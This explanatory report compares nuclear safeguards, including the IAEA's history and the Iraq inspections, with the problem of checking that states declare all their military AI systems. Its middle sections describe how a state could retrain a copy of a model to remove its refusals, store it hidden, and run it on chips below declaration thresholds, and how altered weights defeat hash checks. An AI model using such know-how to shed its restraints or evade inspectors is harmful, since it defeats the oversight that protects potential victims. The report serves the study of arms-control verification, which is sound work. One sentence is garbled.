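# Undeclared Parallel AI Systems and the Completeness Problem in Inspection

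## How inspectors test what a state declares

The completeness problem in inspection is the difficulty of establishing that a state has left nothing out of what it declares to inspectors. For example, a state could promise to build its military AI systems to refuse to take part in unlawful attacks, then give inspectors a list of forty systems, all of which refuse when tested. If the state also runs a forty-first system in an undeclared building, and that system will carry out an unlawful attack, the state is breaking its promise even though every test result is accurate.

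In arms control, a declaration is a state's own account to inspectors of the materials, sites, equipment or systems that an agreement covers. It is correct if everything in it is as described, and complete if it leaves out nothing the state should have declared. The tests on the forty declared systems check only correctness, and better tests of those systems would reveal nothing about the undeclared forty-first.

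The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear inspection, where most of the experience lies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that states which have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. These checks are called safeguards. For about twenty years, IAEA inspectors concentrated on correctness and became good at it, but the way their method worked limited what it could find.

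### Counting declared material

The method is bookkeeping with measurements attached. For each plant, inspectors work out:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 15 kg and ends with 105 kg. The account closes at zero. Had the inspectors measured only 97 kg at the end, the operator would have 8 kg to explain. (Plants that handle powders and solutions never close at exactly zero, since every measurement carries some error.)

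The IAEA's benchmark is the "significant quantity", which its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The figure is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for processing losses, so they are larger than the amount a bomb physically requires. Some critics think they are much too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* contains a proposal, first made for the Natural Resources Defense Council, to cut both by a factor of about eight, which would put plutonium at roughly 1 kg. If the critics are right, a system that reliably detects the loss of 8 kg could still miss enough for several weapons.

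The agency's other unit is conversion time, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal components for a weapon. It is shorter for plutonium metal than for spent reactor fuel.

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
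| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These estimates assume that the state already has every plant it needs and has rehearsed the process. In the IAEA's bulletin (IAEA 2003), Richard Hooper, who had managed the agency's main reform programme of the 1990s, explained that the safeguards department had long set its detection goals equal to conversion times because it had little assurance that a state lacked a secret plant to do the converting. For spent fuel the goal was three months. Once the agency had grounds for believing that a state had no undeclared plants, it could extend the goal to a year. The timetable for checking that a state's declaration of its fuel was correct therefore depended on whether inspectors believed its declaration of plants was complete.

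### What changed after 1991

Material that a state never records adds nothing to either side of the equation, so a state could run a second chain of plants on its own ore, keep it out of every report, and still present accounts that balanced each year. Before 1991, the agency's inspectors verified the state's initial report and then worked location by location, on what Hooper's IAEA article calls the tacit assumption that the report was complete. The discovery that year of a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq, which had a safeguards agreement in force, ended that assumption.

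The agency's Board of Governors, which is made up of member states, then made a series of decisions that Laura Rockwood describes in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. In September 1991 the Board asked the director-general to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's nuclear inventory. In February 1992 it reaffirmed the agency's right to ensure that all nuclear material in peaceful activities is under safeguards. A year later, after inspectors found an anomaly in North Korea, it declared access to additional information and locations there "essential and urgent". The agency sought this access through a special inspection, which goes beyond routine inspections and which it may request when the information a state has supplied is inadequate.

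At the end of 1993 the agency's staff began a reform called Programme 93+2. Some of its measures needed no new legal authority. The most important was that analysts stopped judging each facility separately and began to evaluate the state as a whole. The measures that did need new authority became the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the Board approved in May 1997 and that states may adopt in addition to their existing safeguards agreements.

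A state that adopts the protocol gives inspectors information about its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and reports the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. It opens every building on a nuclear site to inspectors at short notice. They may also collect environmental samples outside declared locations to look for traces of undeclared material.

The analysts check this information for consistency, which is not the same as searching the country. They ask whether the state's production and imports of nuclear material match the use its declared programme implies, whether the equipment it has bought fits the plants it acknowledges, and whether its research makes sense given its stated plans. They also work out each plausible route by which that state could obtain material for a weapon, and look for signs of activity along it. A mismatch leads to questions, which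 the state can answer. Hooper acknowledged that inspectors cannot deal with the completeness problem effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state under inspection.

If the analysts find no indication of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. This conclusion is stronger than the finding it rests on, because it covers all the nuclear material in the state, while the finding is only that the analysts saw no indication of a problem. How well the finding supports the conclusion depends on how likely the analysts were to see an indication if there had been a problem.

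The track record offers limited encouragement. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a study by the former chief inspector Olli Heinonen for the United Nations' disarmament institute, reports that eight cases of non-compliance had reached the Board and that none of the eight states had an Additional Protocol in force at the time. This may be because the protocol deters cheating, or because adoption is voluntary and governments with something to hide avoid it. Some state with a protocol may also have cheated without being caught. The eight cases are consistent with all three explanations.

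### The dispute over legal authority

In 2012, Russia challenged the IAEA's practice of evaluating states as a whole, which led to a dispute over whether the agency needs the Additional Protocol to check completeness or whether the older agreements allowed it from the start. Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive safeguards agreement of its own. It objected partly on grounds of fairness, arguing that evaluating a whole state might let political and subjective judgements into the agency's work. Other governments went further and used the debate to deny that the older agreements cover undeclared material at all.

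Rockwood, writing in 2014, gives the fullest reply. She had worked in the agency's legal office since 1985 and so was not neutral, but her argument rests on documents that anyone can check. The model text for the older agreements, which states negotiated in 1970 and 1971, gives the agency "the right and the obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to *all* the relevant material in peaceful nuclear activities. One government proposed at the time to limit inspection to the material a state reported, but the drafters rejected the proposal.

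This seems to me-too objections about later practice what a signed contract is to a dispute over a handshake.

Put more plainly, the rejected proposal is better evidence of what the drafters meant than anything governments argued forty years later.

Critics answered that the Board's decisions of 1991 to 1993 concerned particular countries, or took the form of a chairman's summary rather than a formal vote. Rockwood points out that the agreements with those countries are the same in substance as all the others, and that the Board has handled matters as serious as Iraq's non-compliance by chairman's summary. A subtler objection is that inspectors may follow up a sign of undeclared activity but may not go looking for one. Hans Blix, then the agency's director-general, had answered that idea in 1995 with the old joke about a man who looks for his lost key under the street lamp because the light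 is better there.

The strongest objection is that nobody can prove a negative, and the IAEA accepts that premise. Blix told the Board that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared activities, and in its glossary the IAEA promises only "credible assurances". That leaves the degree of assurance in question, and no reading of a treaty can settle it.

The agency has the stronger legal argument, but this helps less in practice than one might hope. The older agreements require inspectors to check completeness but give them few tools for doing so, and the agency draws no formal conclusion on completeness for a state without an Additional Protocol. An agreement on AI could avoid both problems by including the duty to check completeness and the access needed to do so in the same text.

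### From nuclear material to AI systems

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting the weights until its outputs improve. Running the trained model to produce outputs is called inference. Both are usually done on AI chips, processors designed to do this arithmetic quickly, and the largest projects use many thousands of them in data centres. The weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

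Here, a restraint is a property that a state has promised its AI systems will have, such as refusing to take part in an unlawful attack. Developers can put some restraints in software around the model, where an operator can switch them off. They can train others into the weights. These are harder to see but no more permanent, because further training changes the same weights and can remove them. Such retraining generally needs far less computing than building the model did. An inspector who tests a model therefore learns about one set of weights on one day, not about what the state has done with another copy.

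*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction between correctness and completeness to AI. Its subgoal 1 is to verify that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules. Inspectors would have to confirm that models and outputs were produced as the state claims (1.A) and that the declared models, data and code have the required properties (1.B). Subgoal 2 is to verify that there are no undeclared uses. Inspectors would have to account for everything that happens in known data centres (2.A) and establish that there are no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used for violations (2.B).

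The scheme lines up closely with the three objectives that the IAEA pursues in states with comprehensive agreements.

| What may be wrong | Nuclear objective, IAEA | AI subgoal, Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A declared item is not as declared | Detect diversion of declared material | 1: declared uses comply |
| A known site does undeclared work | Detect undeclared production at declared facilities | 2.A: all use of known data centres has an explanation |
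| The state has kept a site or stock secret | Detect undeclared material or activities in the state as a whole | 2.B: no hidden data centres or collections of chips |

In the opening case, the inspectors completed subgoal 1 and stopped. They did not know where the forty-first system was running, so they could not tell whether to look harder next at the data centres they knew about or to search for others.

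The parallel is weaker on units, because AI inspection has no agreed significant quantity or conversion time. The framework's nearest substitute for a significant quantity is its scope threshold, since it covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months. That threshold suits rules on building frontier models and deploying them on a mass scale, but it suits the forty-first system less well, since a state that already has the weights may need fewer chips, or less time, to retrain and run a copy. For a restraint trained into the weights, the natural counterpart to conversion time would be the time needed to train it out again, and a sensible inspection timetable would have to start from an estimate of that time.

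Baker and colleagues are fairly hopeful about verification. They describe six largely independent layers, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, and argue that a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself. But they acknowledge that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and that a determined state could probably get round the hardware-dependent layers until research advances considerably. Interviews, whistleblowing and intelligence work could start sooner, but it is unclear how effective they would be. The paper is a working draft that had not been formally peer reviewed, so its optimism about the six layers is best read as a research agenda.

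### Where US-Chinese diplomacy stands

Governments have not yet reached the stage of declaring AI systems. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which cites both governments' statements. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Sharing test methods could one day help inspectors check whether a declaration is correct, but it gives neither country a right to inspect anything.

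Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes beyond the understanding of November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). The Chinese foreign ministry's account, as summarised in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz, mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems.

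Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The two governments have not said whether an officer could approve a whole operation or whether someone must confirm each strike. Until they do, inspectors would have no restraint to test for, and the question of completeness cannot arise. By early December, another Trump-Xi meeting was days away. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) described expanding military contacts, with talks on crisis communication and unsafe encounters, but mentioned no arrangement for verifying AI.

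No international body is publicly known to inspect states for hidden AI systems. Researchers are doing the more detailed work. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose twelve authors include Chinese and American scholars. They examine how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that someone could check, and discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take further research and testing, as well as the involvement of public authorities and industry.

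## What an undeclared parallel AI system would be

An undeclared parallel system is an AI system that a state leaves out of its declaration and runs without the restraints placed on its declared systems. The forty-first system in the undeclared building is one example. A state could obtain such a system in at least five ways, which differ greatly in what inspectors might find. Secretly training a model takes thousands of chips and a large staff, while storing a copy of an existing model takes only a drive and a secure place to keep it.

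### Five cases and the evidence each would leave

Training a second model in secret would leave the most evidence. The French developer Mistral trained its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 3,800 Nvidia accelerators, according to t3n's *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026), and Mistral says it trained the previous model on 3,000 chips. A secret project on that scale would need a building, a large power supply, chips not accounted for in any declaration, and specialists whose absence their colleagues may notice.

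Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, think it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is a draft treaty with commentary. It aims to halt work towards AI that far exceeds human abilities, so they most need to detect training.

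A state with a good declared model has little reason to train another from scratch. It can copy the declared weights and remove the restraints by further training. This is a short job on a modest number of chips, and it leaves behind a new file about the same size as the old one and people who remember doing the work. If they did it in a declared data centre, the site's records might also show some computing that doesn't match any declared task.

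The state could also make such a copy and leave it switched off. Stored weights use no chips or power. The physical evidence is a drive that could be in any office, and if the state has encrypted it, an inspector holding it could not tell the weights from other encrypted data. The remaining evidence is the people who made the copy and hold the key, and probably a written plan for when to use it. Stored weights are arguably not yet a system, so negotiators would have to decide whether keeping them breaks the agreement or only running them does.

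A declared system with an undeclared second configuration is harder to classify. Inspectors know about the building, the chips and the weights, and may have tested the system thoroughly. But they do not know that an operator can turn off a filter, replace the model's standing instructions, or load a small add-on file that changes its behaviour. The evidence would be in configuration files, access permissions and logs, and in any difference between the system that inspectors tested and the one in service. The second configuration would be a clear omission if the declaration listed every permitted configuration, but not if it listed only buildings and weights.

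Companies already maintain such pairs openly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, are one model with two levels of safeguards. KultureGeek's *Mistral Large 4 devient téléchargeable, avec une licence encadrant les hébergeurs* reports that Mistral strengthened the protections in the public version of Large 4 and reserved a variant for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system) for selected partners, who must accept checks and contractual commitments. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that, by Mistral's own measurements, the public version refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests. Neither company is cheating, but if it is normal to keep a less restricted version for trusted users, inspectors who find a second version in a defence ministry will have to ask what it is for, and the ministry will have plausible answers.

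The last case is an openly downloadable model that a state adapts for military use. Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October 2026 under a licence that permits further training. There is no point in asking whether a state has these weights, since anyone may have them. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, said that once a model is out "it's impossible to contain access", according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. Inspectors would have to look for what the state did after the download: the military data it trained the model on, the contractors it paid, and the connections it built to sensors or weapons.

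### How weights differ from fissile material

Nuclear accounting works because when fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) leaves a building, less of it remains inside. This is not true of an AI model's weights, which can be copied out of a building while the originals stay inside.

The equation for material unaccounted for can be applied to copies of a model instead of kilograms of material. If a laboratory begins the year with one copy, receives none, sends one to another site and ends the year with one, the equation gives (1 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −1. In a plutonium account, a negative result would point to a mistake in measurement or record-keeping. Here every entry is accurate, and the result is negative because sending a file does not remove it from the sender's computer. Recording each act of copying as a receipt could fix this, but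 an unrecorded copy would still change none of the entries, and making one takes minutes.

| | Plutonium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Making more | Needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant | Needs a blank drive |
| Size | 8 kg of metal fills about 0.4 litres | A trillion-parameter model fits on a pocket-sized drive |
| Physical traces | Emits radiation and can leave particles that swabs pick up | Leaves records on computers, but nothing an outside sensor could detect |
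| Effect of use | A reactor or an explosion consumes some of it | Running the model leaves the file unchanged |
| Showing destruction | Inspectors can compare what a state destroyed with what it had | Deleting one copy is no evidence about the others |

The difficulty of proving destruction matters most for a state that wants to prove its good faith. If it invited inspectors to watch technicians wipe every drive in a laboratory, they would learn only about those drives. Nuclear inspectors face a related problem when they cannot establish how much material a state originally made, but they can bound their estimate because a reactor can physically produce only so much. The number of copies of a file has no comparable limit.

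AI inspectors would have an advantage that nuclear inspectors lack, because weights do nothing until someone loads them onto chips. The accounting rule applies to chips, since a factory has to make each one and a chip sent to one building is missing from another.

### How many chips a hidden model needs

Large 4 is a convenient model for working this out because its developer has published its size. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, of which 52 billion are active. Only a fraction are active because each step of computation uses just four of the model's 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, plus one shared expert. This saves a great deal of arithmetic but much less memory, because the next step may need different experts and a fast system has to keep all of them ready.

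At one byte per parameter, a common level of precision, the weights take up about 1.05 terabytes (TB) and would fit on an ordinary 2 TB drive. For the model to run at full speed, the weights need to fit in the memory attached to the chips. An Nvidia H100, the chip used as the standard unit of AI computing capacity, has 80 gigabytes (GB) of this memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB, enough to hold the whole model and leave about 230 GB for the text it is processing.

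The earlier model, Mistral Large 3, provides a check on this method. It has 675 billion parameters, so it should take 675 GB of memory at one byte per parameter and about 340 GB at half a byte. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB, slightly too little for the one-byte version and ample for the half-byte one. Mistral indeed recommends a server with newer, larger-memory chips for the one-byte version and says H100s can run the half-byte one.

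Sixteen H100s is also the strictest monitoring threshold among the eight main published proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory. Three of the eight begin monitoring or licensing when a site exceeds a set processing speed. The sixteen-H100 limit comes from the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the other two limits are equivalent to roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. The draft requires states to declare any cluster *above* sixteen H100-equivalents in computing speed or memory, so a machine with exactly sixteen, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could run Large 4 without appearing in any declaration.

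Compression lowers the requirement further. Mistral also released a smaller version that runs on four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Four B200s have about the computing speed of nine H100s.

Scher and colleagues chose the draft's sixteen-chip limit with training in mind. By their estimate, sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which a training run becomes subject to monitoring, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where it becomes illegal. The limit makes building a powerful new model impractically slow, but it was not meant to stop anyone from running a finished one. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent people from using openly released weights, and aim to prevent large modifications to them.

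A state could probably make small modifications to a model without having to report them. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, that the model learns from. At that rate, a state could train Large 4 on about 32 billion tokens before it had to report anything, which is far more text than anyone should need to change how a model responds to one kind of order.

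The number of chips a state would need to run thousands of copies depends on what "copies" means. If each copy has its own set of weights in memory, each one adds sixteen chips. But operators rarely work that way, because one loaded set can handle many tasks at once. If each task needs 4 to 5 GB of its own working memory, the spare 230 GB would be enough for about fifty tasks.

| What the state runs | Sets of weights in memory | H100s needed |
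|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 tasks at once | 1 | 16 |
| 300 tasks at once | 6 | 96 |
| 5,000 tasks at once, sharing weights | 100 | 1,600 |
| 5,000 fully separate copies | 5,000 | 80,000 |

The figure of fifty is an assumption, and long documents or a demand for very fast answers could reduce it severalfold, but the gap between the last two rows is still too large to ignore. A competent operator could do work similar to that of 5,000 AI agents on separate machines with a fiftieth of the chips, at a site that satellites might well miss. Someone who assumes that each agent needs its own machine will look for an enormous data centre instead. The 300-task version would fit in a single 12-metre shipping container, which according to Koopmanschap and Barten can hold about 100 H100-equivalents with nothing distinctive on the outside.

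### The argument from weights to chips

Most proposals for AI inspection concentrate on hardware, and the reasoning behind them comes down to something like this:

1. Inspectors cannot count copies of weights.
2. Hidden weights do harm only when someone runs them.
3. Running them at scale takes many chips.
4. Inspectors should therefore look for chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten hold that wherever there is enough computing capacity to break an agreement, inspectors must have it under control. They divide the work into stopping misuse of the chips inspectors already monitor, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding existing chips that a state has hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. If it fails, inspectors will be monitoring only the computing that states choose to show them.

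Inspectors can check a model's weights by computing a hash, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint for a file. If the hash of the model in service matches the hash of the model they tested, the two files are the same. This helps inspectors verify correctness, but it cannot reveal how many other files exist. Even a search of every computer in the country for the known hash would miss an altered copy, because changing a single parameter produces a different hash.

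Hidden weights do harm only when someone runs them, but the chips that run them need not be hidden. A state with large declared data centres could load its stored copy there, either secretly alongside the declared work or openly after expelling the inspectors in a crisis. In both cases, a search for secret buildings would find nothing beforehand.

Some controls that work well against training would not help either. Scher and colleagues note that training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could insist on slow cables that permit only inference. Those cables would not stop an unrestrained copy of a finished model from running, because it needs only inference.

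Stored weights also have some value while idle. A government can pass them to an ally or a contractor, or rely on them in its war plans, and a rival that suspects they exist may start keeping a reserve of its own. These are reasons to care about possession, but they don't make it any easier to detect, so they do little to weaken the case for looking at chips.

The premise about scale is a real weakness in the argument because it fails when a state can do serious harm with a few chips. The premise is persuasive for violations that depend on volume, such as watching a whole population, attacking thousands of networks at once or using many automated researchers to do AI research.

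Some cyber operations probably fall into this category. The public version of Large 4 scored 79 per cent on CyberGym-E2E, according to Stanciuc, level with the best of the other open models in the comparison. In this test, a model has to find real memory errors in open-source programs, reproduce them and repair them. Mistral presents this as a defensive skill, but an attacker also has to find a flaw and trigger it on demand. Some of Mistral's customers already use the model to look for ways to break into their own applications. An intelligence service could spend months using a sixteen-chip machine to search one foreign ministry's software for flaws.

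There are reasons for caution here. The scores come from Mistral, and finding errors in published code is much easier than getting into a defended network unnoticed, which would still take a lot of work by human operators. A state planning an important operation would also prefer its strongest model, which might be bigger. But a model five times the size would need only about eighty H100s at the same precision, which is still small by the standards of AI data centres.

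Advice to commanders is a clearer counterexample. Suppose the restraint requires a model to refuse to help plan an attack on a hospital. A violation is one officer asking for such a plan and receiving a few pages of text. One loaded set of weights could serve a headquarters where fifty staff officers question the model at once. The number of chips barely affects how serious the violation is, because the harm depends on what the officers do with the answer.

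The framework by Baker and colleagues has a threshold of thousands of chips, which would exclude the hospital case. A lower threshold only partly solves the problem, because searching quickly becomes harder as the threshold falls. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They set their threshold at sixteen chips partly because going lower looked increasingly infeasible.

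Inspection also gets harder over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If the computing needed to *run* such a model fell as fast, which is far from certain, the 1,600 chips in the table would become about 530 after one year and 180 after two. Their draft would restrict research into more efficient methods partly for this reason.

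Whether inspectors should look for chips depends on what the state has promised. If it has promised not to train a new model in secret, inspectors should start with chips. If the promise concerns what a model will advise, the chips needed to break it are cheap, ordinary and exempt from declaration under even the strictest published threshold. Inspectors would have to look at the people who use the advice and the orders that follow from it. If the promise concerns weapons, they could also examine the weapons and the links that carry instructions to them, which are harder to hide or copy than a file.

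### How quickly a stored model could enter service

For a model already stored without its restraints, the counterpart to nuclear conversion time is the time from taking the model out of storage to having it do the job the state wants it for. Transferring the model is the shortest part. A 1.05 TB model takes under six minutes to transfer over a network link of 25 gigabits per second, and a little over two hours over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second. If the chips are already running the declared version of the same model, an operator only has to stop one program and start another.

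Text-based work, such as advice or cyber operations, requires little else. A cautious commander would want to test the model first, since retraining that removes one behaviour can damage others, but the state can run those tests before it stores the copy. A reserve model tested in advance could start giving advice the same day someone decides to use it.

Putting a model into weapons should take longer. Engineers have to connect it to sensors and controls, check that it responds fast enough, and find out what it does when a signal drops out. Crews also have to practise with it. If a state has downloaded an open model but never used it, this work could easily take months, and much of it would happen at test ranges and in contractors' offices, where other people might notice.

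A copy of a declared military model would need hardly any of this. The state would already have built the connections and trained the crews for the declared version, lawfully and in view of inspectors. The unrestrained copy takes the same inputs and produces the same kinds of output, so it can use all of that preparation. An agreement that allows a restrained model in a weapon therefore makes it faster to put an unrestrained one there. The state would still have to check that the copy behaved reliably, which it could do in simulation.

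A hidden copy of a model slowly becomes less useful, which helps inspectors. The file does not decay, but newer versions surpass it and the systems around it change. According to Stanciuc, Mistral's additional training raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, from 28 to 41 per cent in the three weeks or so between its preview and its release. Anyone who had stored the preview version would already have had a noticeably weaker model than the one released. A military copy also goes out of date as engineers change the data formats, maps and radio links it needs to work with.

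A state that wants its reserve to stay useful must therefore keep replacing it. Each time the state updates the declared model, someone has to copy the new weights, remove the restraints again, test the result and put it back in the safe. Every round uses some chips and involves people who know what they are doing and might talk about it. Governments with modest needs can skip these updates, because a two-year-old model that will plan an unlawful attack may be good enough.

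Inspectors could not visit often enough to have warning of a conversion that takes six minutes, or even an afternoon. They would need equipment that monitors the chips continuously, or evidence that someone had already made the copy, retrained it and tested it. Those earlier steps take days or weeks and, unlike the switch itself, require more than a drive.

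## Iraq: a hidden programme missed, then a destroyed one that could not be disproved

Inspectors and governments misjudged Iraq twice, in opposite directions. Before 1991, the IAEA inspected Iraq regularly and missed a large nuclear weapons programme. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because they believed it still had chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had destroyed almost all of them in 1991. The second mistake grew partly out of the first, because Iraq had hidden so much before that few governments believed it when it said it had nothing left.

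### Inspections at Tuwaitha before 1991

Iraq's main nuclear site was the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where it had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. IAEA inspectors visited these facilities twice a year. The facilities occupied little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Thorne had worked in the agency's safeguards department and led one of the inspections after the war.

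The material the inspectors checked was in order. In November 1981, five months after an Israeli air raid on the site, two inspectors counted 39 French fuel assemblies containing about 12.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. This matched the earlier inventories, and they found no evidence that Iraq had broken its agreement, according to Gruemm, then head of the safeguards department.

Over the next decade, Iraq built a second nuclear programme that appeared in none of these accounts. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, in buildings Iraq had not declared. Scientists there tried several ways of enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235). They also extracted about five grams of plutonium from material they had irradiated in one of the declared reactors. Outside Tuwaitha, Iraq had an enrichment plant at Tarmiya, a planned duplicate at Ash Sharqat, a site for making centrifuges at Al Furat and a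 weapons development centre at Al Atheer. It also had nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, some imported and some a by-product of making phosphate fertiliser.

The plant at Tarmiya used electromagnetic isotope separation. Machines called calutrons turn a uranium compound into a beam of charged particles, which large magnets then bend. Uranium-235 is slightly lighter than the rest, so it follows a tighter curve and operators can collect it separately. The United States used calutrons in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned them for a cheaper process, so some people called Iraq's method obsolete. Thorne disagrees, pointing out that modern computers and magnets had improved the method for any state willing to ignore the cost. Few people were looking for calutrons, however, and when inspectors returned after the war, they expected to find a secret enrichment programme based on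 centrifuges.

The earlier inspectors had done what the agency asked of them. The agency judged an inspection by whether it would detect, in good time, the diversion of one significant quantity from the inspected facility. Iraq's five grams of plutonium were about one sixteen-hundredth of a significant quantity. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) explain in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* that the agency had no procedure for detecting a wholly undeclared programme without obvious links to declared facilities. It could in principle have requested a special inspection, but it did not know where to send one. Newspapers had speculated about secret work for years, and national governments held what little firmer information existed.

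Even the declared fuel was less secure than it appeared from the accounts, which showed nothing missing. In 1995 Iraq told the IAEA that soon after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had started a crash programme to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors came every six months, so they might have discovered the loss too late. Iraq did not complete the programme, and after the war its staff showed inspectors the farmland pits where they had buried the irradiated fuel during the bombing.

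Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, argues that Iraq could not have developed most of its secret activities at Tuwaitha if inspectors had then held the powers the Additional Protocol later gave them. Jacques Baute ran the IAEA's Iraq office and had an interest in defending the reforms, but his argument is plausible for Tuwaitha, where the protocol would have let inspectors into every building. The argument is less convincing for Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory. Inspectors would have needed a reason to go there, and Iraq could have moved more of its work to similar sites.

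### How inspectors found the nuclear programme

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 687 in April 1991. The resolution required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors destroy or remove them. The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) for the rest. In 1999 it replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which Hans Blix later led.

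According to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, including places it had not declared. They could also copy any record, interview people, take aerial photographs and send samples abroad for analysis.

These rights alone were not enough. The first IAEA team reached Tuwaitha in May 1991 and found bombed buildings that Iraq had stripped of equipment. The inspectors saw signs of burned records, and someone had scattered debris from elsewhere to cover traces of earlier work. At Tarmiya they noticed a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which made no sense in a transformer factory. They took photographs and left without knowing what the plant was for.

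Other governments supplied the missing information. Reconnaissance images showed that immediately after the team left, Iraqis had dug up large disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha, later identified as calutron magnets. Reports of an electromagnetic enrichment programme arrived at about the same time, and veterans of the American calutron programme studied the photographs of Tarmiya.

The second team went to a military camp to find them, but guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The inspectors then went to another camp, this time without warning. While guards argued with them at the gate, two members of the team climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*,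 a compilation of agency findings by the Federation of American Scientists.

On 7 July, under threat of tougher sanctions, Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods. Inspectors had also begun wiping surfaces with a cloth and having a laboratory analyse the particles. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from an American national laboratory, an inspector recalls that samples from Tarmiya contained traces of nuclear material that electrical manufacturing could not explain. Iraq then had to acknowledge what the plant was.

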